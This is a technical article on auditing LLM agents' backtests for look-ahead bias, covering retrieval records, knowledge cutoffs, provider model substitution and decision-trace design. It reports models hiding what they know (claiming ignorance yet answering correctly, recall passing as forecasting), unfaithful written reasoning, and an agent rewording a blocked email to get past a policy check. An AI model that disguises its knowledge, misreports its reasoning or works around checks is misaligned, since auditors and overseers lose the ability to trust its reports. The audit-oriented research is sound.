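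There is little evidence on how strongly search favours papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering agents that includes a snapshot search service, reports a comparison of matched pairs in which the snapshot slightly favoured such items, about as much as live search did. This suggests that the bias is small, but also that restricting the content did not reduce it.

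The offline part of Wang, Wang and Deng's test environment, FABench, avoids present-day rankings. It holds about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. The search ranks documents mainly by how often they contain the query's words, with more weight given to rare words. It calculates each word's rarity only from documents in the archive, so later events cannot affect the order, and the same query always returns the same list.

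Paleka and colleagues warn that such simple methods may find worse documents. In FABench, the loss was moderate, since agents with the archive alone improved about four fifths as much as agents with both the archive and filtered web search. Some hindsight could still enter through the Wikipedia articles, because the researchers chose them to match the questions, and some of the questions were written with the outcomes visible.

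### What to record for each retrieval

An auditor has to establish three things about a retrieved document, each with different evidence: that it is the text the model received, that this text existed by the decision time, and that later events did not influence its selection.

| Field | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Query, with all filters and settings | What the agent asked for, and whether a repeated search is the same search |
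| Index or engine version | Whether the ranking could reflect later events |
| Ranked results, including unused ones | What else the agent could have chosen, and what it read in the excerpts |
| Capture time | The latest moment at which this text can have first existed |
| Snapshot identifier | Which saved collection to open to find the text again |
| Content hash | Whether the text in that collection is the text the model received |

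The record should include unused search results because an agent reads their titles and excerpts even if it never opens the pages. In the Nikkei run, a log of opened pages would have been empty. It should also include results that a filter removed, with the reason for each removal, so that an auditor can judge the filter. Chai and colleagues' filter dropped four of ten results in one search without notifying the agent. FABench logs its decision on every page it reviews.

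The capture time is safer evidence than the publication date, because a page captured at noon can't contain text written that afternoon. If the capture time is before the decision time, the text passes the check, provided that the system being simulated also had access to it by then. ForecastGym applies this principle by storing every search result with its source, query and retrieval time. If a scheduled collection runs late, the software marks it as missed and does not try to reconstruct it.

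A hash identifies a text but does not date it. A hash calculated in November 2026 shows only which text the model read that month. The operator should calculate it from the exact text that went into the prompt. If software has removed menus or advertisements from a page, the operator should also hash the original page. FABench returns a hash with each page it opens, along with a reference to the exact saved version.

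If the operator runs the search engine, the version should cover the software, its settings, the index, and any model used in ranking. A commercial provider may reveal none of these. The operator can then record the provider's name, the search settings it used, and the time of the search, but an auditor still cannot determine whether later events affected the ranking. The choice of provider also matters. In ForecastGym, about four in five of the addresses came from only one of the four services.

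This evidence is useful only if the agent had no other route to the web. The test environment in *FutureSim* (2026) blocks all network access except to the model's provider, and its search tool sets its own end date. A provider's model may have built-in search, so the record should also show that the operator left it off.

### Tools that read live data

A tool such as the price lookup reads from a database that changes, so the record needs the exact request, the full response, the time of the response and the version of the underlying data. In a backtest, the time of the response shows only when the backtest ran, so the auditor must rely on the data version.

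Suppose the company in the example splits each share into two in 2025. Data vendors commonly halve the earlier prices to keep the series comparable. The tool then returns $48 for a time in May 2024 when the share traded at $96. With quarterly earnings of $1.20, the ratio of price to annualised earnings falls from 20 to 10. The arguments are correct and the response is recorded exactly as the tool returned it, but an auditor who knows that the price data date from November 2026 can look for the split and correct for it.

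A version number doesn't help if the original values no longer exist. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the figures that investors originally saw. If a vendor provides neither versions nor old values, the operator can save the response and record that the version is unknown. The auditor can then confirm what the agent received, but not that it was available at the decision time.

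### The edited article

Suppose the news article in the invented example appeared on 9 May 2024 and reported strong demand for the company's products. In June, the newspaper added a paragraph about an internal review of the first-quarter accounts but left the article's date unchanged. The agent retrieved the article from the licensed archive in November 2026 and sold the share.

An auditor who had only the article's address and publication date would approve it, even though the agent read a paragraph that did not exist at the decision time.

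The capture time and hash show that the operator's copy dates from November 2026. That doesn't prove look-ahead, since the text might have been the same in May 2024, so the record is not yet enough to decide. The auditor then asks the archive for a copy captured before 15:30 on 10 May 2024. If its hash matches, the text existed before that time. If it doesn't, the auditor has to compare the two texts, because even a changed advertisement alters the hash. Here, the comparison shows the June addition, so the article fails the check.

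If the archive has no early copy, the auditor cannot confirm that the agent read the original text. The tester can avoid this problem by using a snapshot from 9 May from the start, because its capture time and hash show which version the agent read. The auditor would still have to check how the agent found the article. If the search index dates from 2026, the auditor can repeat the query with a simple word-based ranking over documents from before 10 May. If the article still appears near the top, its original ranking probably did not depend on later information.

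### Waiting for the answer

A tester can avoid these problems by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but consider it impractical for evaluating models quickly.

The wait for live results depends on how far off the events are. ForecastGym's first set covers events that were due within 14 days. FABench's questions have horizons of up to 184 days, with a median of 62, so running the same set live would take about six months. Each live test also covers different events, which makes results from different periods hard to compare.

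For an investment strategy, the wait can be much longer. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average after T years is 10/√T points, so it takes 16 years for the 5-point average to be twice its standard error. A strategy that makes many independent bets can have steadier returns and need less time, but few would show a clear result before their language model is obsolete.

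A short live test can still help check a backtest. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater on a modest number of open prediction markets, and the results supported their tests on past questions. Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and live scores, but they had only 11 runs of five systems, four of which used the same model.

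ForecastGym combines the two approaches. It saves search results while the questions are open, then lets any number of agents read them after the outcomes are known. Only the first test has to wait for the outcomes. However, an agent can read only what the original queries returned, so a new search strategy needs a new round of collection. An asset manager could start saving its searches this way today, but for decisions set in May 2024 it would still depend on copies that someone saved at the time.

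## Knowledge in the model's weights, and which model answered

Suppose the asset manager has fixed every problem with the agent's documents and tools. The agent read the 9 May 2024 version of the article, used the original earnings figure of $1.20, and saw no price later than 15:15. The sale may still depend on later knowledge. The provider trained the agent's model on data up to January 2026, when the restatement of August 2024 had been public for more than a year. The company's name and the date in the prompt could be enough to make the model more likely to sell. The decision trace would look the same if the agent had worked only from the $1.20 figure.

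No check of the inputs can rule this out. To apply the two-run definition, a tester would have to change what the model learned in training as well as its inputs. The tester can put a different restatement into a database, but can't retrain the model on newspapers from a history that never happened. Fonseca's checker can't inspect the weights either.

### Three dates for one model

People use "cutoff" for three different dates: the date a provider publishes as the limit of a model's knowledge, the date of the latest text in the training data, and the date up to which the model behaves as if it were informed. Outsiders can estimate the third only by asking the model questions. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, looked for all three dates for ten models, although providers had published few of their dates.

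| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Training data, as disclosed | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | To July 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | No date found | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Some collected as late as August 2026 | June 2026 |

The measured boundary can be earlier than the end of the training data because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last few months are thinly covered. The GPT models are harder to test. A tester who trusted Astra's stated date and chose May 2026 would have picked a month whose financial news was already partly in the model's weights.

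To find the boundary, Li and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that became public that month. Guessing would get 25% right. If accuracy falls significantly over time, they fit a curve that starts flat at a high level, declines in a straight line, and ends flat at a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level, though the model may still have learned individual facts from that month.

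Placing the boundary at the end of the decline gives a late date. Sol's accuracy starts to fall after November 2025 and reaches the low level in June 2026, so its stated cutoff lies in the middle of the decline. When the researchers resampled the questions 1,000 times, the middle 90% of Sol's estimated boundaries ran from March to June. The date also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements but August for economic and policy news.

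Other methods give different dates for the end of a model's knowledge. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, repeatedly asked models which way the market had moved after a given month, and used the last month for which more than a tenth of the answers included a claim to recall the outcome. For five of seven models with a published cutoff, that month was three to eight months before the cutoff. For Llama 3.1 70B, it matched the stated cutoff of December 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, instead asked for exact values, such as a month's inflation rate or a closing share price. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same size and stated cutoff as Llama 3.1 70B, fell to chance for values after mid-2021.

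The two Llama models differ, but a plausible reason for the two-and-a-half-year gap is that a model retains the rough direction of events better than exact figures. An agent that only chooses between selling and holding may need only the direction.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can move these dates further apart. If the provider in the example fine-tuned its model in April 2026 on answers that its staff wrote that month, the model's weights may contain some information about that spring even though its main training data end in January. Fine-tuning can also train a model to decline questions about recent events, which makes it appear to contain less information about them than it does.

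A provider's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, can have similar effects without changing the weights. It may contain recent facts, or today's date, which would conflict with a tester's instruction to treat the date as 10 May 2024.

The exact boundary hardly matters for the sale, because the decision time is 20 months before the main training data ends, but it does matter when the asset manager looks for a later period for a cleaner test.

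### Whether the knowledge changes decisions

A model may know what happened and still make no use of it. Jia tested for an effect on judgement by giving 15 models monthly snapshots of the American economy, each limited to figures already published at the time. The models had to propose trading ideas and give a direction for each. The snapshots came in four versions:

- with the date and other details that reveal the period
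- with the date as the only such clue
- with neither
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then measured how much more often the ideas were pessimistic for 11 crisis months than for three calm years. If a model worked only from the figures, adding the date should not change this gap. For Qwen3.6-27B, adding the date widened it by 19.3 percentage points. When Jia gave false dates, the pessimism tended to follow those dates. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted its answers by the false dates than when he sorted the same answers by the true ones.

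All six models from 2026 showed both effects, as did four of the five from 2025. Of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effects, none showed both. This is a problem for backtests because the tester normally has to tell the agent what day it is supposed to be. Hiding the date reduces the effect but doesn't remove the knowledge, and some models can work out the period from the figures. Haiku 4.5 could date 20% of the undated snapshots.

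The evidence on performance is more mixed. Li and colleagues asked models to recall the earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger, for 87% of the results published shortly before its accuracy began to decline, and for 31% of those published after its boundary. In a separate task, the models had to forecast each quarter's earnings using only the accounts available before it. Their errors grew after the boundary, but so did those of an older model that had no knowledge of either period, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sol could often have recalled the result, but there is no clear evidence that it did so when forecasting.

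In another task, four models ranked 30 American shares and funds by expected return. Their performance fell relative to the older model's after their boundaries, but showed no clear decline on Chinese assets. Three of the four had only three months of data after the boundary.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measured the effect on trading returns. Agents adjusted a portfolio of five large technology shares once a month, from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the shares earned about 25% in each period. Agents running three standard models beat that by 14 to 21 percentage points in 2021, but in 2024 their results ranged from 3 points below to 4 points above it. Each model's advantage shrank by between 15 and 22 points.

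The fall may reflect the loss of memorised outcomes, but differences between the periods could also account for part of it. Relative to holding, trading at random did 10 points worse in the second period than in the first, and a simple rule that bought recent losers did 11 points worse. Neither strategy uses memorised outcomes.

The second period also may not have been new to every model. Benhenda gives DeepSeek 3.2 a cutoff of July 2024. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists December 2024 for an experimental version, and Qian and colleagues found no published date. If December is right for the version that Benhenda tested, most of the second period was in its training data, and the collapse in its returns needs another explanation.

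### Self-reports and instructions to forget

A tester might ask the model whether it knows each outcome and discard the cases in which it answers yes. Qian and colleagues tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest rates. They scored accuracy on all 333 facts about the Federal Reserve's rate decisions and on the numerical facts that a model couldn't get right just by repeating last month's value, 1,340 facts in total. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 76% of those, against about 27% by chance, but when asked whether it knew each fact, it answered yes for only 38% of the full set. When it answered no, it was still right 61% of the time.

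In one case, GPT-5 responded that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave a "guess" of $55.51, which was correct. When told to assume that the date was 31 December 2020 and predict the price, it again responded that it did not know and predicted $55.51. Across all the facts, giving GPT-5 a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. To an auditor who read only the trace of such a test, the answers would look like very accurate forecasts.

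GPT-4o was less misleading. When it said it did not know, it answered correctly 34% of the time, close to chance. But a tester can't tell which kind of model they have without measuring its knowledge separately.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tests the related practice of telling a model to ignore what it knows. The researchers gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events were settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after all of the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between their Brier scores on the two groups.

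The later questions were probably not much harder, since human forecasters scored almost the same on both groups (0.232 on the earlier one and 0.243 on the later one). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the last quarter of 2024, scored 0.136 on questions from that quarter. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204 on the same questions. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

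The problem did not show in the models' written reasoning. Three of the models were trained to reason at length, and 98.8% of their reasoning texts contained no references to later events. Yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other six models. A decision trace in which the agent discusses only the $1.20 and the article is therefore weak evidence that nothing else influenced the decision.

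The instruction worked much better for some subjects than others. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics, perhaps because more is written about elections and wars than about company figures. The business result may offer little reassurance for a test on shares, because Qian and colleagues found the most hidden knowledge in questions about share prices. GPT-5 answered 59% of those questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to only 5%.

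### Testing the model on the sale itself

None of these studies can settle whether later knowledge influenced one particular sale. FinCutBench can show whether 10 May 2024 falls within a model's known period. Jia reports an average effect over dozens of dates, and Benhenda reports a return over six months. Qian and colleagues' method comes closest because it works fact by fact.

An auditor could adapt it by giving the same model version no documents and asking which of four figures was the company's restated earnings. One correct answer is weak evidence, since a guess is right one time in four. If the model correctly answers four such questions about separate later events at the company, the probability that it guessed them all is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. The auditor should require a choice each time, because models often respond "I don't know" to questions they can answer correctly.

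Correct answers would show that the model had later knowledge of the company, but not that this knowledge caused the sale. Influence would still be possible if the answers were wrong, because the weights might encode that the accounts were unreliable without encoding the exact figure. An auditor who treats everything in the prompt as a possible influence has to do the same for the weights. By that standard, the auditor cannot certify any decision from inside the training period as temporally consistent, and the record is not enough to decide whether the sale was.

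### Models trained only on earlier text

One remedy is to use a model whose training data end before the decision time. Researchers have built several families of such models, including TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT come in versions with successive yearly cutoffs.

These models are much less capable. The versions that Qian and colleagues tested have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), compared with 70 billion for the larger Llama models. Many of them picked the first option regardless of the question. When the researchers instead scored the probability that TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT gave to each answer, accuracy stayed between 25% and 30% both before and after the cutoffs. The test therefore couldn't confirm that the cutoffs were real, because accuracy before them was already too low for a loss of knowledge to show. An auditor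 would have to rely on the developer's records of the training text.

Larger date-limited models are sold commercially. Benhenda tested the Pitinf family, whose largest model has more than 500 billion parameters and a stated effective cutoff of January 2020. Their advantage over holding the shares changed by at most 1.3 points between the two periods. Both periods fall after the cutoff, so one would expect this stability from a model trained only on earlier data, but the models are proprietary and the returns alone can't prove what was in the training data.

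A 2020 cutoff is also too early for the sale. A real agent in May 2024 could have drawn on four more years of legitimate knowledge, so a poor result might reflect the model's lack of that knowledge. A long backtest would need a new model every year or so, which would make it hard to separate the effects of changes in the model from those of changes in the market.

An older ordinary model may be a better compromise. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and anyone can download its weights. It would suit a test set in May 2024 if its developer, Meta, could show that the fine-tuning used no later material.

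### Which model answered

A test of a model's knowledge applies only to the weights that were tested. The asset manager in the example knows the model only by its name on a hosted service, and the provider can change what runs under that name. Qian and colleagues left one model out of their study because they could not verify which model the service was running.

Some changes are accidents. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the faults, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). In the same year, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok in three separate incidents.

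Resellers may also substitute a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Of 24 model offerings they tested from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which compares answers to specially designed prompts with those of known models. On a test of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while the resold versions scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with a different model as supporting evidence, not proof of what ran. Passing the test once also doesn't show that the same model answered later requests. The failure rate doesn't apply to official providers, but it is a good reason to record who supplied access to the model.

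#### A test for changes, step by step

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that needs only the model's outputs. It uses inputs for which two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely to come first in the output. The model gives each possible token a score. At temperature T, the setting that controls how random the choice of token is, the odds between tokens with scores a and b are e^((a−b)/T) to 1.

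At T = 0.01, a tie gives even odds, but a difference of 0.05 gives odds of about 148 to 1. A minute change in the weights can therefore make a token that appeared half the time appear almost always or almost never. If one token leads by a full point, the same change has no visible effect. The test works as follows:

1. Send many random inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
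2. Send each of these inputs many more times and record how often each token appears. This is the baseline.
3. Send the same inputs again at a later date.
4. Compare the two sets of frequencies. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed.

Finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest output-only method. If a service also returns token probabilities, a tester can use those directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to use them to detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

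The asset manager could run this test before and after the backtest and keep the results in the audit trail. Matching results would suggest that the model did not change in between. They would not show that it was the advertised model, because the baseline could have come from a substitute. Different results could be due to new weights, new hardware or a new system prompt.

#### When only some answers come from another model

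A provider could also send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test that scores how improbable each returned text is under the claimed model. The tester first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an undocumented temperature setting, and then counts the answers that remain highly improbable. When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of tests on any of 26 services that used the claimed model for every request. In one setting it never detected the substitute, an earlier release of the claimed model, even with 400 requests.

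The test could in principle work on stored answers, so an auditor might apply it to decision traces long after the run. But the auditor needs a batch of answers and the weights of the claimed model, which rules out most commercial models. The test cannot establish which model produced the sale.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting subtle changes to a model, such as storing its weights with less numerical precision. They suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can attest to what they are running. The provider would have to install them, and an outside auditor can't force it to.

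### What to record about the model

| Field | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and exact version returned | Whether a general name pointed to different weights at different times |
| Hash of the weights, where available | Whether a replay uses the same weights |
| Provider's build identifier | Whether the serving software changed under the same version name |
| Access route and time of each call | Who supplied the model, and which version was probably in service |
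| System prompt, including the provider's part if disclosed | Whether it contained later facts or a conflicting date |
| Settings, including numerical precision, reasoning mode and built-in search | Whether a test of the model's knowledge used the same conditions |
| Latest dates of training and fine-tuning data | Whether the decision time falls within the period the model may know |
| Stated cutoff and the date the operator read it | What the provider claimed at the time of the test |
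| Results of change tests | Whether the model changed during the run |

The record should include numerical precision because it can change an audit's result. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B with the same weights at three levels of precision. The date widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 17.2 points with 4-bit weights, by 19.3 points at the 8-bit reference setting, and by only 5.6 points at 16 bits. The 16-bit result was not distinguishable from zero.

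The model details available to FinCutBench varied. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers could record a version name with a date, 1 October 2025. For the GPT models, they had only a general name, the version of the access software and the test dates. The server controlled the temperature, so they couldn't record that either.

An operator in that position should mark each missing field as "not disclosed" and keep the provider's reply, if there is one. A blank field could mean nobody asked. The difference matters for the training and fine-tuning dates because the auditor may be able to get them from the provider directly.

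## What a decision trace must contain

An auditor who has dated the article and identified the model still has to connect both to one sale. The operator's log may list a search, a database query and an order within a few minutes of each other, without showing whether they belong to the same decision or what happened in between.

### Five questions

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the five things an auditor's finding must include: the action, the circumstances in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each of these places a different requirement on the record.

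| Dimension | Auditor's question | For the sale at 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | What did the agent read, and what order did it send? |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Did an earlier order fail, and did anyone block or approve one? |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | Does every input have an availability time? |
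| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Who set up the test, and who approved the order? |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Could someone have changed the entries since the run? |

Nian and colleagues argue for the list informally and have no proof that it is complete. The other four items depend on integrity, because an operator who can edit the record without being noticed can give a good answer to every other question.

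Coverage and fidelity separately measure how well a record captures what happened. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct a recorded action that are preserved, averaged over all recorded actions.

Suppose the sale involved five actions (a search, an opened article, a database query, a price request and an order), and an auditor needs the tool, request, response and time to reconstruct each one. A log that lists all five actions but records only the tool and time has 100% coverage and 50% fidelity. The auditor can see that the agent queried the database, but not what the query or the result was. A log that records all four fields for every action except the price request, which it omits, has 80% coverage and 100% fidelity. Because every entry is complete, the auditor has no reason to suspect that a price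 request is missing.

A trace can record every action and still lack context. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The trace shows both actions in full but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. Without this context, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a successful attempt to get around the check.

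Existing tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases. If a record shows no approval, a reader can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

Responsibility similarly becomes unclear when several agents share a task. If one agent asks another to fetch data and the log holds only the second agent's request, the auditor can see which agent fetched the data but not which agent asked for it.

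### How one missing field leaves a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot decide a rule from the record if any field the rule needs is missing from the records of every step that could supply it. This follows because the auditor must find every required field somewhere in those pooled records.

They concede that the result isn't deep. It matters because a log's designer chooses the fields once, for every entry. If the format has no field for when data became available, an auditor can't check the temporal consistency of any decision, even if the log records every execution time exactly. The auditor also can't check any other rule that needs that field, whether it concerns restated accounts, late news or delayed prices.

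The proposition pools fields across steps, which makes it too lenient a test of temporal consistency. If the article had an availability time, that field would count as present even if the earnings figure had no date. An auditor should therefore apply the proposition to each input separately and then combine the results. If any input became available too late, the sale fails because of look-ahead, even if other inputs have no date. If every input was available in time, the sale passes the availability check. If no input is known to be late but at least one has no date, the record is not enough to decide.

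The auditor may still find the date outside the trace, for example in an archive's early copy of the article. If the operator never captured the date and no other record of it survives, the auditor can't recover it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes the same point about stored notes. Without a record of where each note came from and how the agent used it, an auditor can inspect only what the memory contains now. If the agent relied on a note of $1.20 for the sale and later overwrote it with $0.95, the auditor will see only $0.95.

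### Items, steps and links

Wang and colleagues represent a run as a provenance graph, a network of items and steps joined by typed links, rather than as a chronological log. An item is a piece of content that can be compared with other content, such as a document, a tool output or a claim. A step is an event with an actor and a start and end time, such as a tool call or a read from memory. A log line that contains a price request and the answer of $96 becomes a step (the request) and an item (the answer), joined by a "generate" link.

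The graph has nine types of link, in four families.

| Links | Meaning | How someone establishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | A step read an item, produced it, or replaced an older version | Usually, the software logs them as it runs |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | By tracing or comparing the contents |
| Trigger, depend on | Something caused a step, or shaped what it did | Usually by changing or removing the cause and running again |
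| Support, contradict, invalidate | One item justifies another, conflicts with it, or makes it unusable | A person or a model reads both |

One event following another doesn't establish that the two are linked, because an agent may be working on two decisions at once. An article it opened at 09:13 may belong to a different decision from the order it sent at 09:15.

The families distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a sale without supporting it. The restated earnings of $0.95 are good evidence that the share was expensive in May 2024, but the agent was not allowed to use them. An auditor checking for look-ahead needs a record of what influenced the decision. A list of sources for the agent's stated reasons is not enough, because it omits anything the agent read but did not cite.

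Establishing which items influenced a decision is hard, but the software can log a "use" link for each item that goes into the prompt. These links include even items that didn't affect the decision, which suits a cautious auditor. They don't cover anything the model learned in training.

Wang and colleagues also want every link labelled to show whether the software logged it, someone inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. *LEDGER* describes software that runs beside an unmodified agent, captures its messages, tool calls and files, and arranges them into a similar graph. A link that a program derives from a message's text is an inference, even if it appears in the same graph as logged links.

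Protection is the least developed part of the work that Wang and colleagues reviewed. They found no mention of tamper-evidence, signatures or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Both teams chose the works by hand. They also relied on published descriptions, so some systems may have protection that their papers don't mention.

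### The sale as a complete trace

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires each entry to include an actor, references to its inputs, the intended action, the request and the response. It adds that an entry combining a plan, three tool calls and a check is too coarse to show where something went wrong, while one entry per token produces thousands of events in which no decision is visible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds identifiers that link each decision's record to the original request, the agent that delegated the work and the tools that carried it out.

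The table applies this to a version of the invented sale in which the agent used the original article and earnings figure. All the steps ran on 12 November 2026.

| Step | What happened | Links | Availability time of new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12. The test program sends the prompt, with the decision time | Test plan and its author | Written in November 2026 |
| 2 | 09:12. The agent searches the news archive, and the request times out | Follows 1 | Error message only |
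| 3 | 09:13. The agent repeats the search and opens the article | Retry of 2 | 9 May 2024 |
| 4 | 09:14. A database query returns earnings of $1.20 | Follows 1 | 2 May 2024 |
| 5 | 09:14. The live price feed refuses a request because the licence doesn't cover it | Follows 1 | Error message only |
| 6 | 09:14. The delayed feed returns the 15:15 price, $96 | Fallback for 5 | 15:30 on 10 May 2024 |
| 7 | 09:15. The model orders a sale of 10,000 shares | Uses 1 to 6 | None |
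| 8 | 09:15. A risk check blocks the order as too large | Checks 7 | Date of the limit it applied |
| 9 | 09:16. The model orders a sale of 6,000 shares | Revises 7, uses 1 to 8 | None |
| 10 | 09:21. A risk officer approves the order | Approves 9 | 12 November 2026 |
| 11 | 09:21. The simulator carries out the sale | Executes 9, requires 10 | None |

Each row stands for a full entry. Entries for retrieval and model calls include the fields already described for them. The price in step 6 is just in time. Without step 5, an auditor would also have to guess why the agent used a 15-minute-old price.

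The trace should include failed attempts because someone can steer a result by choosing which attempts to keep. A tester who repeats a search until it turns up bad news, then keeps only the last attempt, has chosen the agent's evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators who exclude a run to keep the raw run and record the reason, who made the decision, and any replacement. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under set permissions, requires a permission decision for every attempted tool call. Denied calls get a cancelled outcome so that nobody mistakes them for calls that went through.

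An approval is useful only if it applies to the exact order that the system executes, a principle that *Janus* (2026) traces to payment regulation. Step 10 should therefore contain a hash of the order in step 9. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check in QuantHarness, a system that develops trading strategies with a language model and has another stage review each strategy before freezing it. In 14 runs, the researchers swapped the strategy between approval and freezing. An identity check caught all 14 swaps, but with the check off, all 14 unapproved strategies went through.

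The approval in the table may also reflect hindsight, a problem that live trading doesn't have. The risk officer gave it in November 2026 and may well have remembered the restatement of August 2024. The approval came too late to influence the agent's decision, but it did affect which sales count towards the test's returns. The asset manager could avoid this by replacing the officer with a fixed rule that was in force in May 2024.

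The prompt in step 1 has a similar weakness. Someone wrote it in 2026, so its date can't rule out later facts, and the auditor has to read the text to look for them. A limit such as "sell above 22 times earnings" counts as a later fact if the author chose the number after seeing how prices moved.

Each operator currently uses its own format for decision traces. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) calls for a common event format, which would let auditors use the same methods on traces from different systems.

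### The model's written reasoning

Between steps 6 and 7, the model may write several paragraphs about why the share looks expensive. The trace should include them, labelled as model output. Wang and colleagues assign the origin "declared", the weakest in their scheme, to any link supported only by such text, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions.

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the answer often stays the same, which means it did not depend on those steps. Researchers also put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning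 mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to match its real process when the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. It also describes models that keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. A model probably doesn't need much written reasoning to choose between selling and holding, so the text is a poor guide to why it sold.

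If the model wrote, in a test scenario dated May 2024, that the company would restate its accounts in August, the auditor would have strong evidence that the model had received later information. The absence of such statements proves little, as the tests of hidden knowledge showed.

### Reading, replaying and rerunning

An auditor can test a trace in three ways. They can read it, checking its dates, links and gaps without running the agent. They can do a frozen replay, which runs the agent again but answers each tool call with the recorded response. Or they can do a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again.

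An auditor can read any trace, including one from a model that no longer exists, and reading is enough for the availability check. A live rerun tests something different from the other two methods, because the database may now return $0.95 and the archive may return the edited article. A changed decision could therefore come from the agent or from its sources.

The model may have changed too, even if the service returns the same model name, as *FIDES-Live* (2026) notes in a study of trading agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats resending a prompt to a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

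Anyone setting up a frozen replay has to decide whether to run the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that can freeze the model's answers along with the tools'. A full replay of this kind checks only the ordinary code in between, for example whether the order program turns the model's output into a sale of 6,000 shares. The software can also run selected steps live. In one recorded incident, a program read a request for about $1,000 of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul kept the recorded model output and ran a corrected order program on it, which blocked the trade.

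Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions of all six incidents, as expected, because the tests used simulated models with fixed answers instead of real ones. Replay fails if a step reads something that the trace doesn't contain, such as the computer's clock.

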